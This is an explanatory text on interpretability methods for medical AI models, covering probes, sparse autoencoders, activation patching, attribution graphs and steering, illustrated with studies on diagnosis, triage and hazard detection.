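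A precise question specifies the change, the output and the patients. An expert can ask "In what share of X-rays from older children does adding the hospital tag change the conclusion to pre-puberty?" rather than the vague "Does the network use the hospital tag?" Adebayo and colleagues used the precise version to confirm that their network had learned the shortcut, and it separated the shortcut networks from the normal ones far more clearly than the heat maps did.

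Altering inputs to test the model directly also has limits. The altered inputs have to be realistic, or the results may describe how the model treats impossible patients. Someone also has to suspect the tag before testing for it, though a heat map of a tagged X-ray can suggest what to test. Even a clear result shows only that the tag changes the conclusion, not how the network processes it between the pixels and the output.

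## Tracing the steps inside a network

An expert has to examine a network's activations to describe the steps between its input and its output. Researchers mainly use four tools for this. They use several of these to look for internal features, which are patterns of activations that stand for something a person can name, such as fever or preeclampsia.

| Tool | Question it answers | What the user needs | Main cost |
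|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Do the activations at this layer contain a particular piece of information? | Activations, and examples with known answers | Collecting the examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features are active? | Activations for a large number of inputs | Training a second network and naming its features |
| Activation patching | Does this activation affect the output? | The ability to overwrite activations during a run | One extra run for every activation tested |
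| Attribution graph | How did the active features lead to this output? | The weights, and activations from every layer | Training a replacement for part of the model, then reading each graph |

A hospital that buys a sealed X-ray product or sends questions to a chatbot over the internet gets only the outputs, so it can't use any of these tools. Outside researchers mostly study models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Anthropic has applied the tools to its own Claude models.

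### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents a patient as pregnant when the note says only "30 weeks gestation". The researcher runs the model on several hundred notes, half of them about pregnant patients, and records the activations a₁, a₂ and so on at one layer. The probe is then a weighted sum of the same form as Heckerling's rule:

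probability of pregnancy = sigmoid(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

If the probe also works on new notes, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where the information appears and fades.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained to separate true statements from false ones. The information needed to do this was available in the early to middle layers, but in later layers it was either lost or no longer readable by a weighted sum of the activations. A wrong diagnosis therefore does not prove that the model lacked the relevant information, since its earlier activations may have distinguished true from false.

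The main weakness of probes, as Sawant and Krejčí point out, is that a model may contain information without using it. For example, a probe might read a patient's sex from a network that detects fractures, even if sex has no effect on the network's conclusion. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) trained probes on every layer of a Llama and a Qwen model that had answered medical questions. Some wrong answers contained false medical facts, while others had mostly correct facts but faulty logic. The probes could read these failures from the activations, but shifting the activations in a fixed direction did not correct them. One possible reason is that the models were not using the information the probes read.

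A probe also detects only what someone has thought to look for. In a joint report by several research groups, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe probes as a supervised method suited to testing a hypothesis. They contrast probes with sparse autoencoders, which can help researchers form new hypotheses.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used this standard version:

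z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training chooses the weights W and the offsets b.

In the earlier two-neuron example, "fever" was 0.8 on neuron A and 0.6 on neuron B, and "rental contract" was 0.6 on A and −0.8 on B. Suppose the activations are 0.8 and 0.6, and the encoder's weights match the two patterns. The fever feature gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, and the contract feature gets 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The decoder multiplies the fever pattern by 1 and recovers the original activations exactly. An expert can now report that the fever feature is active, which they couldn't tell from either neuron alone.

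In a real network, training has to find the patterns. It does so by minimizing the sum of two penalties:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first penalty is the reconstruction error, which measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, but they capture less of what the network represented. Some designs replace the second penalty with a fixed limit. *Glyph* (2026), for example, keeps only the K highest-scoring of 8,192 features. It applies this limit to lists of numbers that large pretrained networks compute from medical images, reports and lab results.

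Renzulli and colleagues applied their autoencoder to MedCLIP, a network that turns a chest X-ray into a list of 512 numbers. The autoencoder had 8,192 features, about 16 of which were active for a typical image. It reproduced 98 percent of the variance in MedCLIP's numbers, although 30 percent of the features were never active.

The features have no names at first, so the researchers showed MedGemma, Google's medical image-and-text model, the X-rays that activated a feature most strongly and prompted it to describe what they had in common. They then tested each description by giving MedGemma new images, half of which activated the feature, and asking it to pick the ones that matched. Guessing would score about 50 percent. Twenty-one different descriptions scored above 70 percent, compared with two for MedCLIP's original numbers. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the features,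 the scores fell.

These names are still approximate. The best one, at 82 percent, combined several findings: "severe pulmonary edema", trapped air and air under the skin. Others mention tubes and cardiac devices, so those features may respond partly to equipment. The researchers also measured how widely each feature's correlations were spread over 14 standard X-ray labels. The spread was 2.25 bits for the autoencoder and 2.38 for the original numbers, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 and 5.2 labels, respectively. By that measure, the features are only slightly more specific than the numbers they replaced. Renzulli and colleagues want medical experts to check the names.

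Another problem is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder learns several narrow features instead of one general one. Four of the 21 features in MedSAE have names that begin with "right-sided pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung) and then add different details. An expert who looked at only one of them could wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the effusion.

Other medical studies report similar trade-offs between using few features and accuracy. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, reproduced up to 94.1 percent of the variance in medical image networks. They recovered up to 87.8 percent of the original performance on later tasks with only ten features. *PSF-Med* (2026) studied why MedGemma's answers sometimes change when a user rewords the question. It reused an autoencoder from the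 general-purpose Gemma family instead of training a new one. At the chosen layer, about 77 of some 16,000 features were active for each token, and they explained all but 0.54 percent of the variance.

### Activation patching

Probes and autoencoders show what a network represents, but not whether those representations affect its conclusion. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the conclusion changes.

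Suppose a language model completes the sentence "The most likely diagnosis is" for two patients. The researcher subtracts the model's score for "angina" from its score for "pneumonia", so a positive result favors pneumonia. The result is 3.0 for patient A, who has a fever and crackles, and −1.0 for patient B, who gets chest pain when she climbs stairs. The researcher then runs the model on patient B again, but replaces one activation with its value from patient A's run and lets the model compute everything after it as usual. The result is now 2.0. The share of the difference that the patch restored is:

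(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75 percent

This one activation is enough to change the conclusion for patient B from angina to pneumonia. But if the model carries the same information from layer to layer, patching any of those layers might restore 75 percent. The percentages for different activations can therefore add up to far more than 100, so they don't measure how much of the diagnosis each activation contains.

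Patching can only detect the effects of things that differ between the two runs, so the choice of patient B matters. If both patients had a fever, the result would not show where the model processes fever. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for where models store knowledge of drug classes, makes its second prompt by swapping words. The alternative, adding random noise to the activations, may disrupt the model in ways that no real prompt would. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results also depend on how large a part of the model the researcher patches and how they score the output. It treats a successful patch as evidence that an activation contributed in that set-up, not as a description of the whole algorithm.

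A full search takes a lot of computation because it needs one run for every activation tested. Patching each of 80 layers at each of 100 tokens would take 8,000 runs for one pair of patients. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution patching, which takes less computation because it estimates the effects from gradients. Researchers can then confirm the most promising results with exact patches.

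*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used patching to find where the language model OLMo-7B-Instruct represents a patient's gender. The model wrote short case descriptions of patients with various conditions. Replacing the activations of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in a single middle layer consistently changed the patient's gender in the text, so an expert could trace gender in these descriptions to that layer. Race was harder to locate because it involved several tokens in early and middle layers.

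### Knowledge maps of medical language models

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, combined patching with three other methods to map where five language models process medical knowledge. They removed one layer at a time and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how much the answers deteriorated. They also measured how sensitive the output was to the weights in each layer, and where activations for similar symptoms, diseases or drugs began to form clusters. Their map of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, looks like this:

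| Knowledge | Layers |
|---|---|
| Patient's age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly also 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Drug doses | 0–40, less certain |

Most medical processing seems to take place in the first half of the model. However, the maps are coarse, with the range for drugs covering more than a third of the layers, and they don't show what the model does in those layers. Removing a layer can also understate its importance if other layers compensate. Removing layers severely degraded the answers of Gemma and MedGemma but affected the other models less.

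Some of the results would be hard to guess from a model's answers. At layer 37 of Llama 3.3, the activations jumped between patient ages 17 and 18 instead of changing smoothly with age, which probably reflects a distinction between minors and adults. In many layers, the activations for late stages of Parkinson's disease were closer to those for a healthy person than the activations for earlier stages were. Drugs clustered more by medical specialty than by how they work in the body. These results can suggest which layers to patch, but they don't explain the model's conclusion about an individual patient.

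### Attribution graphs and replacement models

An attribution graph shows how the features that are active for one prompt affect each other and the output. A sparse autoencoder isn't enough to build one, because it describes the activations at one point in the network and not the calculation that leads to the next point. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a related network called a transcoder. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and learns to imitate its output, using a small number of active features. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

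a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the information arriving at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalizes errors in the imitation and features that are active too often.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. The researchers also built a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model. This replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded cases where the original was wrong or very confident.

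Researchers can't explain the original model's answer using a replacement that often gives a different one, so they correct the replacement for each prompt. They calculate the difference between each MLP's real output and its imitation, and add it back as an error node. They also copy the original model's attention patterns for that prompt, which determine how information moves between words. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, though not necessarily by the same steps.

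Because the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. It equals the activation of the first feature times a weight that depends on the prompt. The effects on a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Here are invented numbers for a preeclampsia feature:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
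| High blood pressure | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Abnormal liver tests | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error node | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 5.5 |

This is the same kind of sum as Heckerling's rule, except that the inputs are features inside the network. An expert could say that pregnancy contributed 55 percent of the total, but would have to add that 13 percent came from something the transcoder did not capture.

A complete graph can have millions of such connections, even for a short prompt. Software removes the least important ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and other endpoints and lowers the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20 percent. Hundreds of features often remain, so a researcher groups similar ones by hand under labels such as "preeclampsia".

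Most of the computing goes into training a cross-layer transcoder, before the first graph is made. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. A trained reader can then usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours, if the method works on that prompt, but testing the result takes longer.

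### The preeclampsia case

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in her right upper abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to choose one other symptom to ask her about.

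The model's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt.

The attribution graph shows these steps:

1. Words in the prompt activate features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests.
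2. Together, these activate a group of preeclampsia features. Pregnancy has the largest effect, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contribute less.
3. The findings also activate features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system (the gallbladder and bile ducts), which can cause pain in the same place.
4. The preeclampsia features activate features for signs that would confirm the diagnosis, including visual problems and proteinuria. These raise the scores of the two most likely answers.

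The researchers identified the preeclampsia features by looking at other texts that activate them. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, some to descriptions of the symptoms, and some to any discussion of the condition.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its main finding on the original model. They suppressed the preeclampsia features and had Claude answer again. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms became less active, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disorders, the rival diagnosis. So the original answer depended on the preeclampsia features, and without them the rival diagnosis determined which symptom Claude would ask about.

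The experiment is convincing because the new answer was specific and medically sensible. If the researchers had only damaged the model, an irrelevant or garbled answer would have been more likely. However, they suppressed a group of features at once, so the experiment doesn't confirm each connection in the graph. In such experiments, they also usually push features to a negative value, which is a larger change than switching them off.

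*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, compares this result with the graph we would expect if the model had only learned which words tend to occur together. The connections in that graph would run straight from the words in the prompt to "visual disturbances", with no diagnosis in between. The paper concludes that the graph can justify trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

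With this graph, an expert can tell the doctor much more than with attribution scores: "The model combined the pregnancy and the high blood pressure into a representation of preeclampsia, and then chose a symptom that would help confirm it." This explanation would still fail the prediction test for many changes to the patient's details. If the woman's blood pressure were 135/85, for example, a second expert could not work out the model's answer from the graph, because the graph's weights and attention patterns apply only to the original prompt. The researchers would have to run the model again and draw a new graph.

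Lindsey and colleagues describe the case as simple, with textbook symptoms and one clear leading diagnosis. They also give two similar, shorter examples. For a woman with a sudden severe headache that began at the gym, features for bleeding around the brain led to a question about neck stiffness. Features for meningitis were also active, although that diagnosis was unlikely. For a student with fever, confusion and a stiff neck, meningitis features led to a question about a rash.

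### The heart-failure case

The paper's last medical example is harder to explain. A 45-year-old man has had gradually worsening tiredness and slight shortness of breath for a month. He has to rest after climbing stairs, and his ankles swell a little in the evenings. When asked which one question to put to him, Claude suggested asking about chest pain.

The graph contains features for heart failure, for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart) and for heart symptoms in general. All of them raised the score for "chest". The heart-failure features make sense, because they received input from the features for swollen ankles and breathlessness. But the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the man's symptoms, so it is unclear what activated them.

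Asking about chest pain helps distinguish the two conditions because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether the immediate threat to life from acute coronary syndrome had affected its choice of question. A third possibility is that the model has simply learned to associate heart symptoms with chest pain.

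Claude then wrote an explanation that emphasized urgency. The explanation is plausible, but the graph doesn't show whether it is correct. An expert could accurately list the features that raised the score for "chest" and still not know why the model chose that question.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They do not give a separate figure for medical prompts. The preeclampsia case therefore shows that a model can work through recognizable diagnostic steps, but not how often it does or how often a graph would reveal them.

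Error nodes are one cause of failure. They affect other features, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. When the researchers gave Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led Claude to refuse. Clinical notes full of unusual abbreviations might cause the same problem if the transcoder saw few of them in training.

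Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature on option B, but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph for a multiple-choice medical exam question could likewise omit the step a doctor cares about most.

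The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Suppose a normal blood test suppresses a model's "heart attack" feature, so the model chooses a different diagnosis. Nothing about heart attacks would appear in the graph, though ruling one out was a crucial step. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they suspect it matters, or compare the graph with one for a patient whose blood test is abnormal.

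Grouping features by hand adds a subjective step. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before they measured the effects of suppressing them, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But the features in a group are not identical, and some of the differences could matter for another patient. Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes in naming features even for simple addition, where they could check every case. They expect the problem to be worse for less clear-cut subjects, which surely include diagnosis.

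Finally, the replacement model may reach the same answer through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects between features that their graphs predicted with the effects of switching features off in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were fairly good for the next few layers and much worse for distant ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a toy model whose steps were known in advance. The transcoder turned calculations with several steps into sums of single steps, and the penalty that keeps most features inactive encouraged this. A medical graph that connects symptoms directly to the answer would therefore be weak evidence that the model had skipped the diagnosis, since the transcoder might have removed that step.

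### Newer tracing methods

Several groups have since reproduced the method on models that anyone can download. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, computes graphs and lets users test them by changing features, if someone has already trained transcoders for the model. According to the joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia by the time the report appeared. These graphs had much the same strengths and gaps as the originals, and the small models tended to have less interesting mechanisms than Claude. The report calls a graph an "execution trace" because it records one run, not the general procedure. To describe how a model usually diagnoses preeclampsia, an expert would have to compare graphs for many patients.

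*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, a general-purpose model that accepts both images and text. Such models could in principle read an X-ray together with the patient's history, so this brings tracing closer to clinical use. Human experts still derive the final diagram from the graph by hand.

Other researchers are trying to automate that work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses software to group related features. *ADAG* (2026) has a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarize what activates each group and how the group affects the output. One of its test sets concerns harmful medical advice. Automatic descriptions save time, but they can make a weak grouping sound convincing, so someone still has to test them against the model.

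In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the model's own neurons instead of using transcoders. They don't replace any part of the model with an imitation, so there is no second network to train and there are no error nodes of the usual kind. They tested the method on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using sentences in which the verb has to match a singular or plural subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice almost perfectly. They also found small groups of neurons that handle the intermediate step when the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

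This result is surprising because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A few neurons can account for a particular behavior, but each may still have other roles in other contexts. Matching a verb to its subject is also much simpler than making a diagnosis, which may require many more neurons. If the method works on clinical prompts, though, groups that can't train a transcoder could use it to trace a model's steps.

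*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, another way to reduce the computation required. The method records activations while the model processes many inputs, then fits weighted sums that predict later features from earlier ones, with a penalty that removes weak connections. On a benchmark of small models with known circuits, it was about as accurate as methods that estimate the effects of interventions, and much faster. It produces one diagram for a whole task, so it could help describe how a model usually handles suspected pneumonia, while an attribution graph describes the model's answer for one patient.

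The method never changes an activation, so its connections show which features vary together, but not necessarily which ones affect others. For example, features for fever and cough might both predict a later pneumonia feature even if only the cough feature influences it. Yin and colleagues present their diagrams as an efficient map of the strongest dependencies and do not claim to recover each connection's exact causal effect. An expert would need to test a connection with an intervention such as patching before using it to explain a patient's diagnosis.

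## Testing whether the traced steps produce the conclusion

A probe can show that information can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model used it to reach its conclusion. The model used the information if changing it would have changed the conclusion. Suppose a patient's notes mention that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a language model recommends ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in such patients. Even if a probe can still read the warfarin from the model's last layers, that doesn't justify telling the doctor that the model took the drug into account, because the recommendation suggests that it did not.

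### What makes an intervention convincing

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene on it. Besides patching, they often use steering, which adds a fixed pattern, called a direction, to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

A simple way to get a direction for heart disease is to subtract the average activations for other notes from the average for notes about heart disease. The number α sets how much of the direction is added or subtracted. If adding the direction makes the answer "heart disease" more likely and subtracting it makes that answer less likely, the later layers probably respond to the direction.

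A strong enough push in any direction will change some answers, so researchers compare the result with pushes of the same length in random directions. Suppose the heart disease direction corrects 20 of 100 wrong answers. If random directions correct only 3, the direction's content matters, but if they correct 18, almost any disturbance would have had a similar effect.

Researchers also have to choose a layer and a strength, and they may try more than a thousand combinations. The best combination will look good partly by luck, so they need to measure its effect on cases they didn't use to choose it. If the direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, they can train a second one and check whether they get the same result. A finding that depends on one autoencoder's set of features may not be a fact about the model.

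When an intervention seems to have no effect, it helps to count how many answers changed at all. An intervention too weak to change anything cannot show that the model ignores the information.

### Steering toward a disease category

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, tested 11 models that anyone can download. For every model, they compared steering with random directions and used held-out cases, but they made the other checks for only some models. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each of which medical coders had labeled with a diagnosis code from ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases. The researchers grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory diseases. They chose directions, layers and steering strengths on half of the summaries and measured the results on the other half.

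The features clearly contained information about the chapter. The best single feature for a chapter separated its notes from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the five Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the six Gemma models. The features also responded to more than the name of the disease. All ten of the best features for a chapter were active on full notes. In the Qwen models, only two or three of them were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and on average fewer than one was active on notes from a neighboring chapter.

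To test for use, the researchers asked each model to choose the chapter from 17 lettered options and added the direction for the correct chapter just before the answer. The table shows seven of the models, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Probability of the correct letter before steering | Change | Change beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.9 | +4.4 |
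| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 11.1% | +7.8 | +6.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, pretrained | 9.9% | +0.6 | +4.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 48.3% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 55.3% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 49.6% | +1.9 | +2.5 |

The researchers used four controls: random directions, directions built from shuffled chapter labels, the direction of a wrong chapter, and the pattern that most directly raises the score of the correct letter. The last control did not reproduce the effect, so the chapter directions did not simply encode the answer letters.

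Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models use these directions. The evidence is good for the Qwen models but much weaker for the Gemma models. For two of the Gemma models with 27 billion weights, the margin of error includes zero. In the pretrained 4B model, steering added only 0.6 points, and most of the 4.1 in the last column comes from the damage that random directions did. The researchers suggest MedGemma-4B's result may reflect its dictionary, which they borrowed from the model that MedGemma-4B is based on.

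The study also shows that information can be readable at a layer where changing it has little effect on the answer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a probe could read the chapter about equally well at nearly every layer. Yet changing the strength of the push moved the probability of the correct letter by 28 percentage points at some layers and by only 2 at others. A researcher who intervened at the layer where a probe worked best could easily pick one where the push has little effect and wrongly conclude that the model does not use the chapter.

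II-Medical-8B's activations separated the chapters more strongly than any other model's, but it gave the same letter for about 98 percent of notes and was right 6 percent of the time. Steering at a suitable layer raised the probability of the correct letter from 6.2 to 13.5 percent, so some of the chapter information could affect the answer once the researchers amplified it.

Three of the models wrote free-text diagnoses for 1,624 notes each, and steering produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred. The gain in the one Gemma model was not statistically significant. An earlier attempt to steer that model had changed 13 answers, while a random direction changed 12, because the push was tiny compared with the model's activations. A properly scaled push changed 118 answers. Without those counts, the earlier attempt would have looked like evidence that the model did not use the direction.

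These gains required the researchers to know the correct chapter in advance. They argue that hospital staff often know a patient's department, but choosing the chapter by department would steer the model toward the wrong one for a cardiology patient with pneumonia. The notes also included the written discharge diagnosis, so the experiment tested whether models use a disease category they can read in a finished note, not whether they can work one out from symptoms.

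The published prompt also has errors. For example, it lists codes 390 to 459 as diseases of the sense organs, but in ICD-9 they are circulatory diseases. If the models were given this version, the correct letter for a heart patient would depend on whether one goes by the category's name or its code range.

The researchers also trained a new dictionary for II-Medical-8B. Its chapter directions closely matched those from the borrowed dictionary, with an average cosine similarity of 0.835, where 1 means the same direction. This is only weak evidence that the two dictionaries have similar individual features, because each chapter direction is a difference between averages over many features. Any dictionary that rebuilds the activations well should give similar averages.

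A surgical trainee and a medical student compared answers to orthopedic questions without knowing how the model had produced them. They preferred the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal activation 56 percent of the time, which could be chance. They did so 76 percent of the time in the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activation. The directions might therefore help choose between answers, but this evidence comes from only 38 cases and one model.

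### The same case with two answer formats

Researchers can also keep the clinical text the same and change only how the model has to answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) had three models answer the same 60 cases in two formats. In one, the model wrote free-text advice, and in the other it chose a letter for one of four options: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

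The effect of the format depended on the model. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55 percent of cases with letters and 72 percent in free text. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 82 and 72 percent. Qwen3-8B also did somewhat better with letters, but the difference was not significant.

To find out where the formats diverged, the researchers trained probes to recognize the 28 cases for which emergency care was an acceptable answer. They tested them on the activations for the case text and on those at the position where the model chooses its letter:

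| Model | AUROC on the case text | AUROC where the letter is chosen | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 33 of 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 49 of 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 45 of 60 |

The researchers had also picked out three features in each model that respond to medical text but not to other text. These features were active on the case descriptions, but in every case and every model, all three were at zero where the model chose its letter.

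The models may still have been using medical information at that point. Qwen's urgency probe was close to guessing there, yet the model chose 45 correct letters. Always answering "within 24 to 48 hours" would have given 38, because many cases had two acceptable answers. But Qwen also correctly answered five of the eight cases in which the patient only needed monitoring at home, so its letters did depend on urgency.

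The probe could have missed the information for at least two reasons. It could read only what the sparse autoencoder had captured, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error was about 34 percent at that layer. Attention in the model's few remaining layers could also still bring in information from the case text. A probe that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the information.

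Results from another tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, support this caution. All 60 descriptions of the position where Gemma 3 12B chose its answer letter were mainly about the multiple-choice format, but each also mentioned medical content. The earlier result showed only that three particular features were inactive.

Intervening on format-related features in Gemma 3 4B changed at most 2 of 60 answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore treat their features as a way to read the model, not to control it. They leave open what causes the difference between formats and plan to use patching next.

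The researchers' clearest causal evidence came from changing the prompt. Gemma 3 4B got 14 cases right in free text but wrong when it answered with a letter. In all 14, it chose the letter for "in the next few weeks" when the correct answer was "within 24 to 48 hours". The researchers then reassigned the letters to the options in all 23 other possible ways, and the model's average accuracy rose from 55 to 70 percent, close to its free-text result. An expert could therefore say that the original assignment of letters caused many of this model's errors, without knowing which activations were responsible. Reassigning the letters made little difference to the other two models.

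### Missed hazards that a probe can detect

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's errors by changing its activations. They used 400 cases, of which physicians had classified 144 as hazards and 256 as benign. A physician had written half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes.

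Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45 percent. Yet a probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the information the model encodes and its output.

They tried four methods to close the gap. Three used Qwen, and one used Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts. The "separator" in the table is the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards.

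| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features of a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Raising random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching along a correction direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
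| Separator, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Separator, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling corrected a fifth of the missed hazards, but suppressing random concepts corrected even more. The weak version of the separator also did no better than a random direction. The strong version was the most successful intervention but left 60 of the 79 errors uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at the same strength.

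Even the best result may be too favorable, because the researchers built the separator from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. The comparison also leaves out the 256 benign cases. If the push simply made the model recommend urgent care more often, it would correct missed hazards but also cause false alarms in those cases.

### Does the model really know about the hazards it misses?

The claimed 53-point gap is the difference between an AUROC and a sensitivity, but only sensitivity depends on a threshold. A model could rank every hazard above every benign case and still detect only 45 percent of the hazards because its threshold was too high. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96 percent of cases correctly, while the model answered 281 of the 400 correctly, or 70 percent. That 26-point gap is still large, but it is about half the claimed size.

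*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a threshold can matter in triage. An earlier study had found that the consumer product ChatGPT Health caught only 48 percent of emergencies. Yamin and colleagues asked several models, including the one reportedly behind that product, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. These probabilities ranked the cases with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers told the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

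The threshold was only part of the explanation, because the product caught fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities would allow at the same false alarm rate. Yamin and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the product exactly. But their results show that a model can have a high AUROC and a low sensitivity even when it uses what it represents about the patient. The only problem may be that its threshold for recommending emergency care is too high.

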